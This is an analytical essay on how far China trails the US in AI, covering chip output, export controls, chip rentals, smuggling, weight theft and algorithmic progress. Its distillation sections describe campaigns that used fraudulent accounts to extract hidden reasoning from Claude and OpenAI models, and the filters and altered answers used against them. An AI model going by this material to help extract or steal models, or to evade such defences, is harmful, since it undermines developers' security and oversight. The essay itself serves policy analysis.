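A chip factory starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. A lithography machine projects circuit patterns onto it with light, and other machines etch material away or add layers. The factory then cuts the wafer into dies, the small rectangles that hold the circuits. The yield is the share of dies that work. To make an AI chip, the manufacturer joins one or more working dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply data quickly. Engineers then connect thousands of these chips into a cluster that can train a model. The scarcest part limits total output, so extra wafers don't help a programme that has run out of HBM.

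China is furthest behind in lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it isn't allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can print finer circuits than usual if they expose the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

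SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses these machines to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips with a process called 7-nanometre. Rhodium Group finds that SMIC can't move to finer processes without a significant loss of yield. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, is already moving most of its advanced production to 2-nanometre and below. Its capacity for processes finer than 7-nanometre is more than 11 times Huawei and SMIC's capacity at 7-nanometre.

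China has begun making its own DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported in July that a state-owned company, Aishengna, was leading the work, with about five machines planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. The machines still need testing and are far behind ASML's. For now they are mainly a backup in case Western governments stop the sale or repair of foreign machines.

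The EUV machine is at an earlier stage. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, relays a December 2025 Reuters report that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, finished a prototype in early 2025 using parts from older ASML machines. At the time of the report, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

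According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, a Chinese company called Langdao Silex exhibited a light source in 2026 with a claimed output of 15 watts, three to five years away from commercial use. ASML's early demonstration machines used sources of about 10 watts in 2007. It introduced the 250-watt class for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. That improvement took more than a decade, which suggests how much work may remain for Langdao. Langdao also seems to measure its output at a point in the machine that gives a higher reading than the point ASML uses. A follower should need less time than ASML, because it knows the design works and can take old machines apart. But it also needs extremely precise mirrors, and China's are still less accurate than those the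 German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could hold Huawei back sooner than lithography does. The United States has banned sales of HBM to China, so Chinese chipmakers will depend on domestic supply once they use up their stockpiles. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung control about 85 per cent of the world HBM market, and the American company Micron has the rest. China's main hope is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which aimed to start mass production of an older generation, HBM3, in 2026. Rhodium considers that plan unproven. CXMT has done well in ordinary memory, where its products are two to three years behind the best and its share of world capacity has risen from 10 to over 16 per cent since 2024.

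Even with enough finished chips, developers need clusters that can run for weeks without failing. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 using only Chinese chips, but no Chinese laboratory has matched the best American models that way.

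### From wafers to computing power

Rhodium estimates that Chinese factories could supply dies for about 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 in its pessimistic case and more than 6 million in its optimistic case. The pessimistic case assumes that yields are poor and a quarter of 7-nanometre capacity goes to these chips. The optimistic case assumes that half the capacity goes to them and half the dies work. Doubling the capacity explains a factor of two in the fivefold difference, and yield must explain the remaining factor of 2.5, so the pessimistic case implies that about 20 per cent of dies work. SMIC does not publish its yields, so both yield figures are assumptions.

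The table works through the two cases. It assumes that SMIC and Huawei can process 50,000 wafers a month, that 80 large dies fit on each wafer, and that each chip needs two dies. These round numbers are illustrative, but they reproduce Rhodium's totals.

| Step | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month for Ascend chips | 12,500 | 25,000 |
| Wafers a year | 150,000 | 300,000 |
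| Dies a year | 12 million | 24 million |
| Working dies | 2.4 million (20%) | 12 million (50%) |
| Chips | 1.2 million | 6 million |
| H100-equivalents | 0.6 million | 3 million |
| Compute compared with 6 million Nvidia Rubin chips | 1% | 6% |

The last two rows use the Ascend 950DT, a chip Huawei has yet to release. US export rules rate a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The 950DT performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, so its rating is 8,000, half that of Nvidia's H100, which is about 16,000.

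Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Its newer Rubin chip performs about 17.5 times as many 4-bit operations per second as Huawei's 950DT. If Nvidia sells 6 million Rubins in 2027, Huawei will produce between 1 and 6 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. An analysis that Anthropic cites gives 2 per cent for that year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue has more than doubled in a year, so the company may well sell more than 6 million Rubins, which would lower Huawei's percentage.

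Usable compute will be lower than the table shows if memory runs short. Each 950DT has 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so 6 million of them would need 864 million gigabytes. If Chinese suppliers could equip only 2 million chips, the optimistic case would fall from 3 million to 1 million H100-equivalents, and the other dies would sit in storage. Until CXMT has shown that it can make HBM in volume, a planner should expect a result closer to the pessimistic case.

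China had 4.6 million H100-equivalents in late 2026. A year of Huawei's output would add 13 per cent to that stock in the pessimistic case and 65 per cent in the optimistic one, while the world's stock may be growing by about 150 per cent a year. At that rate, if Huawei were China's only source of new chips, China's share of the world's compute would fall even in the optimistic case.

### Buying, smuggling and renting

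Chinese companies could legally buy some better chips in 2026, but few reached the mainland. In January the US government began considering licences for the H200 case by case. This chip has about the same raw speed as the H100 and is two generations older than Rubin. The conditions included independent testing, a 25 per cent tariff and a limit of half the quantity sold to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). The first deliveries arrived in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's allowance was thought to be as high as 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

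Washington approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing held up most of the imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 chips each by November, and that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and similar chips to China, without explaining why. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter, about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*.

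The chips in Hong Kong are probably the quickest new supply available to a Chinese emergency programme. Beijing could admit them with a single decision, and Washington would find it hard to stop chips already on Chinese territory. They would provide about 600,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Huawei's output for 2027 in the pessimistic case. But this supply could be used only once, since Nvidia has no plans to send more.

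Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents covers the period up to the end of 2025, and controls have since tightened. In November the US began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. Malaysia said its data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An emergency programme could pay smugglers more, but it would need larger shipments, which are easier to notice.

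Chinese companies could rent the newest Nvidia chips in other countries instead of importing them. The US had banned the sale of advanced chips to these companies but appeared to allow such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres spread across South-East Asia to meet the demand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, now maintains that these rentals have been illegal since 2023.

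A new American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, explicitly covers rented computing power. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it uses restricted American chips to give a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. That limit is under 1 per cent of the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, according to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026). A Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts from unconnected data centres, which might be enough for experiments but not for training a flagship model.

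Zhipu AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the model is late. One of Reuters' anonymous sources, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, partly blamed American developers' better defences against distillation. The new rule is not the main reason for the delay so far, but the source said it could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

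Moonshot has more to lose because it trains its models mostly on rented foreign chips. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. According to one of the sources, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all foreign computing power, and capacity inside China could not replace what it lost. It is looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. These are internal expectations reported by unnamed people, but they fit the national figures, in which rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute.

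Rented compute is a poor basis for an emergency programme because the leader can withdraw it when the follower needs it most, at little cost to itself. The investment bank Jefferies thought the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, but Nvidia expected no effect on its total sales because other customers were waiting for chips.

### What emergency money can shorten

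A new chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, according to industry sources cited in Sytsma's RAND study. The range isn't specific to China, which might finish a plant near the lower end because it builds data centres faster than the United States. But a finished building can't produce chips until its lithography machines and other tools arrive, and engineers then need time to raise the yield.

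An emergency programme can do more with existing plants. China's 7-nanometre lines make almost only AI chips and processors for Huawei's phones, so the government could order SMIC to make fewer phone processors. If AI chips went from a quarter of capacity to half, AI die output would double. The first extra chips would take several months to appear, because a wafer takes that long to pass through an advanced plant. Huawei would lose phone sales, but the programme could compensate it.

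Raising the yield from 20 to 50 per cent would help even more, since it would multiply output by 2.5 without another lithography machine. A programme can pay for more test wafers and attract engineers from abroad. But engineers have to find the cause of each defect, change the process and then test new wafers to see whether the change worked. They can run several trials at once, but they can't process each wafer much faster.

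| Measure | Earliest effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting the H200s held in Hong Kong | Weeks | About 600,000 chips, once |
| Making AI chips instead of phone processors | Several months | Memory, and the number of 7-nanometre lines |
| Raising yields | Gradual, over months or years | Repeated trials on slow production lines |
| Making HBM in volume | 2027, if CXMT succeeds | Unproven technology |
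| Building a plant with DUV machines | About 2.5 years | Foreign tools and repairs |
| Making chips with Chinese EUV machines | 2028 to 2030 for the first working chips | Light source and mirrors |

China's chip industry probably isn't short of money. It has the national chip fund and eager investors. CXMT's shares rose by 470 per cent when they began trading in Shanghai in July, according to a headline in The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). The EUV project is already a national priority under one of Xi Jinping's close allies, with Huawei coordinating state institutes and private companies. Declaring an emergency would add little because the project is already organised like an emergency effort.

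An emergency mobilisation could even reduce supply, because foreign companies still have about three-quarters of China's market for chipmaking tools. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from repairing controlled machines in Chinese plants or supplying spare parts. Without repairs and parts, the machines would gradually break down. Congress might be more willing to pass such a law if Beijing announced a crash programme, so China would do better to stockpile parts first and announce the programme later, if at all.

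China could retaliate by withholding tungsten, molybdenum and special magnets, which toolmakers need. If the United States were behind, vulnerability to such a cutoff would be the main weakness of its programme. Although it has many chips, it would depend on factories in Taiwan and minerals from China. Rhodium cites an estimate that rare earth mines outside China take about eight years to develop on average, which is longer than a chip plant takes.

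### The dispute over export controls

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls hold China back during the years that matter most. Anthropic, which would benefit, wants the US government to close the remaining loopholes. It thinks that doing so and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The AI Futures Project, which would prefer an international agreement to a race, also thinks the controls work. It estimated in 2025 that they made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, even though enforcement was poor.

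Critics reply that the controls forced China to build its own industry. Jensen Huang argued as Nvidia's chief executive that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. ASML's finance chief objected that the MATCH Act would push China to build its own tools. Both had sales to protect, but figures from Rhodium support their argument. From mid-2024 to early 2026, the five largest Chinese toolmakers' sales in China grew by 36 per cent a year, while those of the five largest foreign toolmakers fell by 3 per cent a year. A factory that may lose access to foreign tools has good reason to buy Chinese ones and help improve them.

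Anthropic answers that Beijing began funding a domestic chip industry years before the controls, and the national fund does date from 2014. Beijing's refusal of most H200s also suggests that China would have built its own industry even with Nvidia's chips on sale, which counts against Huang's argument. But the refusal may also show that Beijing learned from earlier bans not to rely on American suppliers. The EUV project, for example, seems to have begun around 2019, a year after Washington started pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales. The controls probably made China's toolmakers grow faster, but they were not the reason China wanted its own toolmakers.

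Much of the dispute depends on when AI will have its decisive effects. If they come in 2027 or 2028, the controls clearly help the leader. At best, China's EUV machine would have produced its first working chips by then. Huawei would still be making a few per cent as much compute as Nvidia, and a stronger Chinese industry in the 2030s would come too late to matter.

China's position could be much stronger in the 2030s. If its first EUV chips work between 2028 and 2030, and it only then starts building a full-scale plant, the plant would open between about 2031 and 2036, assuming construction takes 2.5 to 6.5 years. China could save time by building the plant while engineers are still testing the machine, but it would risk finishing the plant with no working machines to install. The AI Futures Project reached a similar range in its 2025 forecast. It expected significant Chinese production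 in the early 2030s if the US enforced its controls weakly, and in the late 2030s if the US enforced them strictly and extended them to tools and components.

By then the controls would have lost much of their force, and China could combine its own chips with plentiful electricity. In that case the critics would be right that pressure in the 2020s had helped create a stronger rival. But a Chinese chip industry would not guarantee that China caught up, because the leader's industry will have advanced too. In Sytsma's model, a hardware lead shrinks by half in about two to seven years if nothing renews it, but a leader that keeps investing its extra income in hardware can maintain or widen its lead.

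Between these cases, from about 2029 to 2031, the effect of the controls depends on how well Washington enforces them. Strict limits on repairs and spare parts could keep China's existing plants from expanding just as demand for AI chips peaked. Weak limits would let SMIC keep adding DUV lines, and many mediocre chips might be enough for China to match a particular American model, though not to run its own model on the same scale. For a programme that has to deliver within three years, a planner in Beijing should count on chips from DUV machines, the H200s in Hong Kong and whatever the country already has.

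## What a follower can take from the leader

Building a chip industry takes years, but a method or a finished model can reach a follower in days. The follower can learn from the leader's demonstrations and publications, hire its researchers, train on its models' answers, or steal its methods and weights. A shortage of chips limits how much the follower can do with what it gains.

| Channel | How fast it works | What the follower gains | Main limit |
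|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing that something works | At once | A direction for its own research | The leader's secrecy |
| Papers and open-weight models | Days | Methods, or a complete model | The leader keeps its best work private |
| Hired researchers | Months | Unwritten know-how | Few want to move |
| Distillation | Weeks | Particular skills of a released model | The leader's defences, the follower's compute |
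| Stolen methods | Months | Cheaper or better training | Compute and skill to apply them |
| Stolen weights | Days, once it has the file | One complete model | Security beforehand, chips afterwards |

### Demonstrations, publications and people

When the leader shows that a method works, a follower can stop using chips on the alternatives. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview showed that a model answers hard questions better if it first reasons at length. OpenAI hid the reasoning and revealed little about the training. Even so, DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model, the forerunner of R1, ten weeks later. Ten weeks is too short to start from nothing, so DeepSeek was probably already working on the idea and learned from the demonstration where to concentrate. A follower without a team already working on the idea would have gained much less.

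Papers and open-weight models give a follower more to work with. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its training on the same day, so American researchers could study both immediately. The leading American companies release less. OpenAI has released some open-weight models, but it keeps its best ones private, and outsiders have to infer how it made them.

A researcher who changes employers brings unpublished knowledge, such as which promising ideas failed at large scale. In December 2025 Tencent made Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. A recruit like this can save a laboratory months of failed experiments, but their knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as they leave the old job. An emergency programme could offer more money, but it would have trouble recruiting many people, because most Chinese-born researchers in the United States have stayed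 there, and secrecy and travel limits would make the job less attractive.

A follower can gain similar knowledge by stealing methods instead of hiring the people who know them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into a supercomputer, while working with Chinese technology companies. He copied the files over about a year, beginning in 2022.

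Situational Awareness argued in 2024 that the secrets of a leading American laboratory could be worth as much to China as a cluster ten times larger. That is one writer's judgement, but the basic reasoning is sound. A better training method makes every later run more productive, while a stolen model is only one product. The follower still has to adapt the method to its own chips and test it, which takes compute. The leader's researchers will also replace the method eventually, so the follower has to keep stealing to stay level.

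### The distillation dispute

In distillation, the follower sends a large set of questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. It can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts. The most valuable material is the teacher's reasoning, the steps it writes before the final answer, but developers now hide most of this from users.

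Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Academics have used companies' models for distillation too. Prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects. The dispute is about companies that secretly distil a rival's model on a large scale, in breach of the rival's terms of service.

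Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, which it said redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A follower can therefore start collecting data from a new model almost immediately, and most of the delay comes from training on that data.

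The US government joined in on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint notice. The notice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu AI). The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They said distillation made development significantly faster, but gave no figure.

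Some of the notice's details are wrong or odd. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which is odd because OpenAI published it as an open-weight model.

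Two days after the notice, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported far more exchanges than the company had in February. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists them by company. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, more than 23 million to Moonshot, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and 3.4 million to Zhipu in June and July. These add up to nearly 190 million, about 12 times the February total, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

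Beijing called the accusations unfounded and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Beijing accused Washington of wanting a monopoly. It also promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A year earlier, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, the company said that it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it collected contained some text written by OpenAI's models.

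Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, and the company benefits if Washington acts on them. But OpenAI has described something similar. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July and says that the operators extracted hidden reasoning without breaking into the company's databases. There is fairly strong evidence that large-scale distillation happens, but much weaker evidence on how much it has helped the Chinese developers.

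### How much distillation contributes

A rough calculation suggests that distillation provides far less text than a model's initial training uses. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the total would be 150 to 750 billion. Even the higher figure is only about 5 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V3's initial training. The answers are worth far more per token than ordinary web pages, but a student model still needs its own expensive initial training before it can learn much from them. Anthropic notes that effective distillation takes a minimum amount of compute.

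The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how capable the resulting model will be. Anthropic counted far fewer exchanges by Zhipu than by Alibaba, yet American government testers rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic says Zhipu took some of those skills from American models, so a small amount of well-chosen data may have been enough. Zhipu's own research may also explain the result, and Anthropic's counts exclude anything the companies took from other developers.

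Timing also limits the contribution. The three agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 in July, so the data can have affected only the last weeks of training. The data might still have improved the final model noticeably, because developers teach a model many practical skills late in training.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* outlines an internal study of what student models gain from a teacher's hidden reasoning. All the students started from the same pretrained model. Some learned from what users normally see, which is the final answer, a summary of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. Others also received the exact reasoning. The second group generally did better on cyber tests and kept its advantage after further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens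 AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The study supports the companies' decision to protect the reasoning first, but it doesn't show how far behind the students would have been without a teacher, which a planner needs to know.

A reasonable estimate is that distillation shortens China's lag by one to four months, though this is a judgement. The upper end is the difference between open-weight models' lag on public tests and their lag on private ones, part of which distillation may explain. The true figure could be higher if Chinese developers would otherwise have to spend scarce chips producing the same training data themselves. Anthropic's projected lead of 12 to 24 months can't be used to isolate the effect of distillation, because it also depends on tighter chip controls.

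### What the October defences changed

On 12 October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99 per cent less data because of new safeguards. The company made it harder to move Claude's reasoning between accounts, added a filter that recognises attempts to extract it, and banned or limited persistent offenders. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company reported that the filter wrongly blocks less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. The safeguards cost Anthropic money, because distillers had been paying customers.

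OpenAI reported a similar improvement in November. In its tests, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request in 54 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Both reductions are large, but each developer measured its own defences. Attackers who have lost a valuable source of data will also look for new ways to extract it.

The safeguards mainly protect the reasoning, so a follower can still learn from ordinary answers. It can also buy records of other people's conversations with the models through legitimate accounts, a practice Tom's Hardware describes as hard to stop. The agencies want American companies to go further, for example by giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers or secretly switching them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models,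 CISA warns* (2026).

A follower can also use the leader's models as research assistants. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal training systems and study new model designs. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its software. Such help is harder to distinguish from normal programming work. In June the programmer Willison (2026) quoted an Anthropic announcement that Claude Fable 5 would quietly become less effective for people building competing models, which the company expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of its traffic.

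So far the main sign of an effect in China is the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5. This is weak evidence, because it is only one model and Zhipu was also short of compute, which could explain the delay.

An emergency programme could quickly pool the data that each Chinese company collected before October, because the government could order them all to share it. No defence can now block this. If Anthropic's counts are right, a national project would then have the answers and reasoning from nearly 190 million exchanges. But most of that material comes from models released by the middle of 2026, so it would become less useful with each new American release.

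### Stolen weights

Stealing the weights gives a follower the whole model, including skills it might not have thought to distil. The file is small, even though making the model took a lot of work. At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive.

Published assessments suggest that a determined state could probably get such a file. The RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five levels of security, the highest of which would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. It concluded that no company could reach that level yet and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic raised its security in May 2025, it did not claim to be able to stop the most capable state attackers. Both assessments are more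 than a year old, and the companies may have improved since. Outsiders have no good way to tell, because companies rarely publish their weaknesses and successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet.

Theft lets a follower catch up with the leader, but the gap reopens if the follower then advances more slowly. Suppose a follower eight months behind steals the leader's newest model, which cuts its lag to zero. If it then advances half as fast as the leader, it will be six months behind after a year and eight months behind again after 16 months. To keep its lag below eight months, it would have to steal again or use that time to speed up its own work.

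Models can lose their value much faster than this example implies. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by the middle of September because other companies had released better models, according to The Korea Times. A stolen model could be overtaken just as quickly. It might already be out of date when the follower obtained it, if the leader had secretly trained a successor.

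A follower that steals the model also needs chips to run it. If the leader can run a million copies and the follower has a tenth as much compute, the follower can run about 100,000. The number would probably be lower at first, because the leader designed the model for its own chips and the follower's engineers would have to adapt it. A hundred thousand copies could still search a great deal of software for flaws, but they could not match a leader using its million copies to run businesses or do research.

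Stealing the weights would also get around the October defences. A follower that runs the teacher on its own machines can record the teacher's full reasoning without the risk of having its account blocked, and use it to train smaller models that suit its own chips. Generating the teacher's answers also takes compute, using chips that could otherwise serve users or train something else.

If China were ahead, American agencies could also try theft, and CNAS thinks they should prepare for it. The United States has enough chips to run a stolen model widely. Its agencies might not need to steal from developers that publish their weights or sell access, and American companies already learn from Chinese models this way. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

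### Waiting until the same capability needs less compute

A follower short of chips can also wait. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute, so the follower will later be able to train a model that only the leader has enough chips to train today.

If the leader trains a model with 100 units of compute and the follower has 10, the follower can train an equally good model once the compute needed for it has fallen tenfold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the wait in months is 12 × log 10 / log r. The last column of the table gives the wait for a follower with a third of the leader's compute, which is 12 × log 3 / log r.

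| Fall in compute needed each year | Source of the rate | Wait with a tenth of the compute | Wait with a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 25 months | 12 months |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 15 months | 7 months |
| 16 times | Scher, low estimate | 10 months | 5 months |
| 60 times | Scher, high estimate | 7 months | 3 months |

The lowest rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months. That interval implies that a tenfold fall takes between 17 and 47 months. The study covers only initial training, not the later stages that have produced much of the recent progress.

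*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts models on a common scale of ability even if they were evaluated on different tests. The researchers consider its estimate of about six broadly consistent with earlier estimates, though higher. The figure is uncertain partly because companies seldom disclose how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it.

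The two highest rates come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of the Artificial Analysis index with the least compute. He warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes. The result is also sensitive to his method, ranging from 16× to 60× a year. Training towards public tests would raise his estimates, since it lifts scores more than general ability.

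The higher rates fit China's record better. DeepSeek had between a tenth and a fifth of OpenAI's compute, according to the AI Futures Project's 2025 estimate. If it had a tenth, a lag of eight months implies that the compute requirement falls by a factor of about 32 a year. If it had a fifth, the factor is about 11, which is still well above three or six.

The Chinese developers also read papers, distilled American models and in some cases rented more chips than they owned. Scher's rates already include that sort of help, because a small model trained on a larger one's answers counts as having reached the larger model's level with less compute. An analyst who starts from a rate of 16 or 60 and then subtracts more months for distillation would be counting it twice. If the leader cut off all such help, a follower might progress at closer to the rates of three or six and have to wait more than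 a year.

A follower with very few chips may gain less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many of the improvements since 2012 save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

If pooling compute raised the follower's largest training run from a tenth of the leader's compute to a third, the wait would fall by just over half, whichever rate is right. At six times a year, for example, it would fall from 15 months to seven. But if the leader's compute then grew faster than the follower's, the wait for each new model would lengthen again.

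## Calculating a catch-up time

The earlier example of a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time came from a November 2026 preprint by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. The preprint also gives a formula for catch-up time, which accounts for the follower learning less as it gets closer to the leader. Gan uses the formula to study pauses in AI development, but it can also give a rough idea of what an emergency programme could achieve.

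### The formula

Let G be the capability gap, measured in months of the leader's normal progress. If the leader has made six months of progress since it was where the follower is now, G is 6. The leader's normal speed is 1, or one month of progress per month. The follower's speed is:

a + δG

Here a is the follower's own research, and δG is diffusion. The number δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. If δ is 10 per cent, a follower six months behind gains 0.6 months of progress a month this way, and a follower two months behind gains only 0.2.

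This fits the common view that Chinese AI progress relies heavily on American progress. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued that slowing American AI would slow China too for this reason.

If the leader stops, the catch-up time follows in four steps:

1. The gap shrinks at a speed of a + δG.
2. Let H be the gap plus a/δ. The speed a + δG is the same as δH, so H shrinks in proportion to its own size, like a radioactive substance decaying. After t months it has fallen to e^(−δt) of its starting value.
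3. H starts at G + a/δ. The follower draws level when the gap is zero, and H is then a/δ.
4. H therefore has to shrink by a factor of 1 + δG/a, which takes ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

With G = 6, a = 0.203 and δ = 0.133, the factor is 4.9 and the catch-up time is 12 months. The follower covers more than two-thirds of the distance in the first half of that time.

| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Follower's speed |
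|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower would need six months if it could keep up its initial speed, and about 30 months if it had to rely on its own research from the start.

### Where the six and the 12 come from

Gan's two starting numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post that the AI Futures Project wrote in about a week. The group estimates that the United States leads by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It says catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. Both numbers are judgements, and the post shows no calculation for either. For the lead, Gan uses six months, the middle of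 the range.

These two judgements determine a and δ. A follower that stays six months behind must be moving as fast as the leader, so a + 6δ has to equal 1. The formula also has to give a catch-up time of 12 months. Only a = 0.203 and δ = 0.133 satisfy both conditions, and they imply that diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress. Gan finds that, with the same catch-up time, diffusion would supply 94 per cent if the lag were four months and 58 per cent if it were eight. The model therefore shows only that, if the lag is six months, a catch-up time of a year implies that China depends mostly on diffusion. It can't prove that either is true.

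China's computing power allows a rough check. Gan assumes that research has square-root returns to compute, so a laboratory needs four times as much compute to work twice as fast. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that DeepSeek had between a tenth and a fifth of OpenAI's compute. If both used their compute equally well, DeepSeek's own research would run at 32 to 45 per cent of OpenAI's speed. A follower with that research speed would need 9 to 10 months to catch up from a six-month lag, or 12 to 13 months from the eight-month lag that the 2026 measurements support. A year is therefore a reasonable guess for China, though it may be slightly too long if the lag is only six months.

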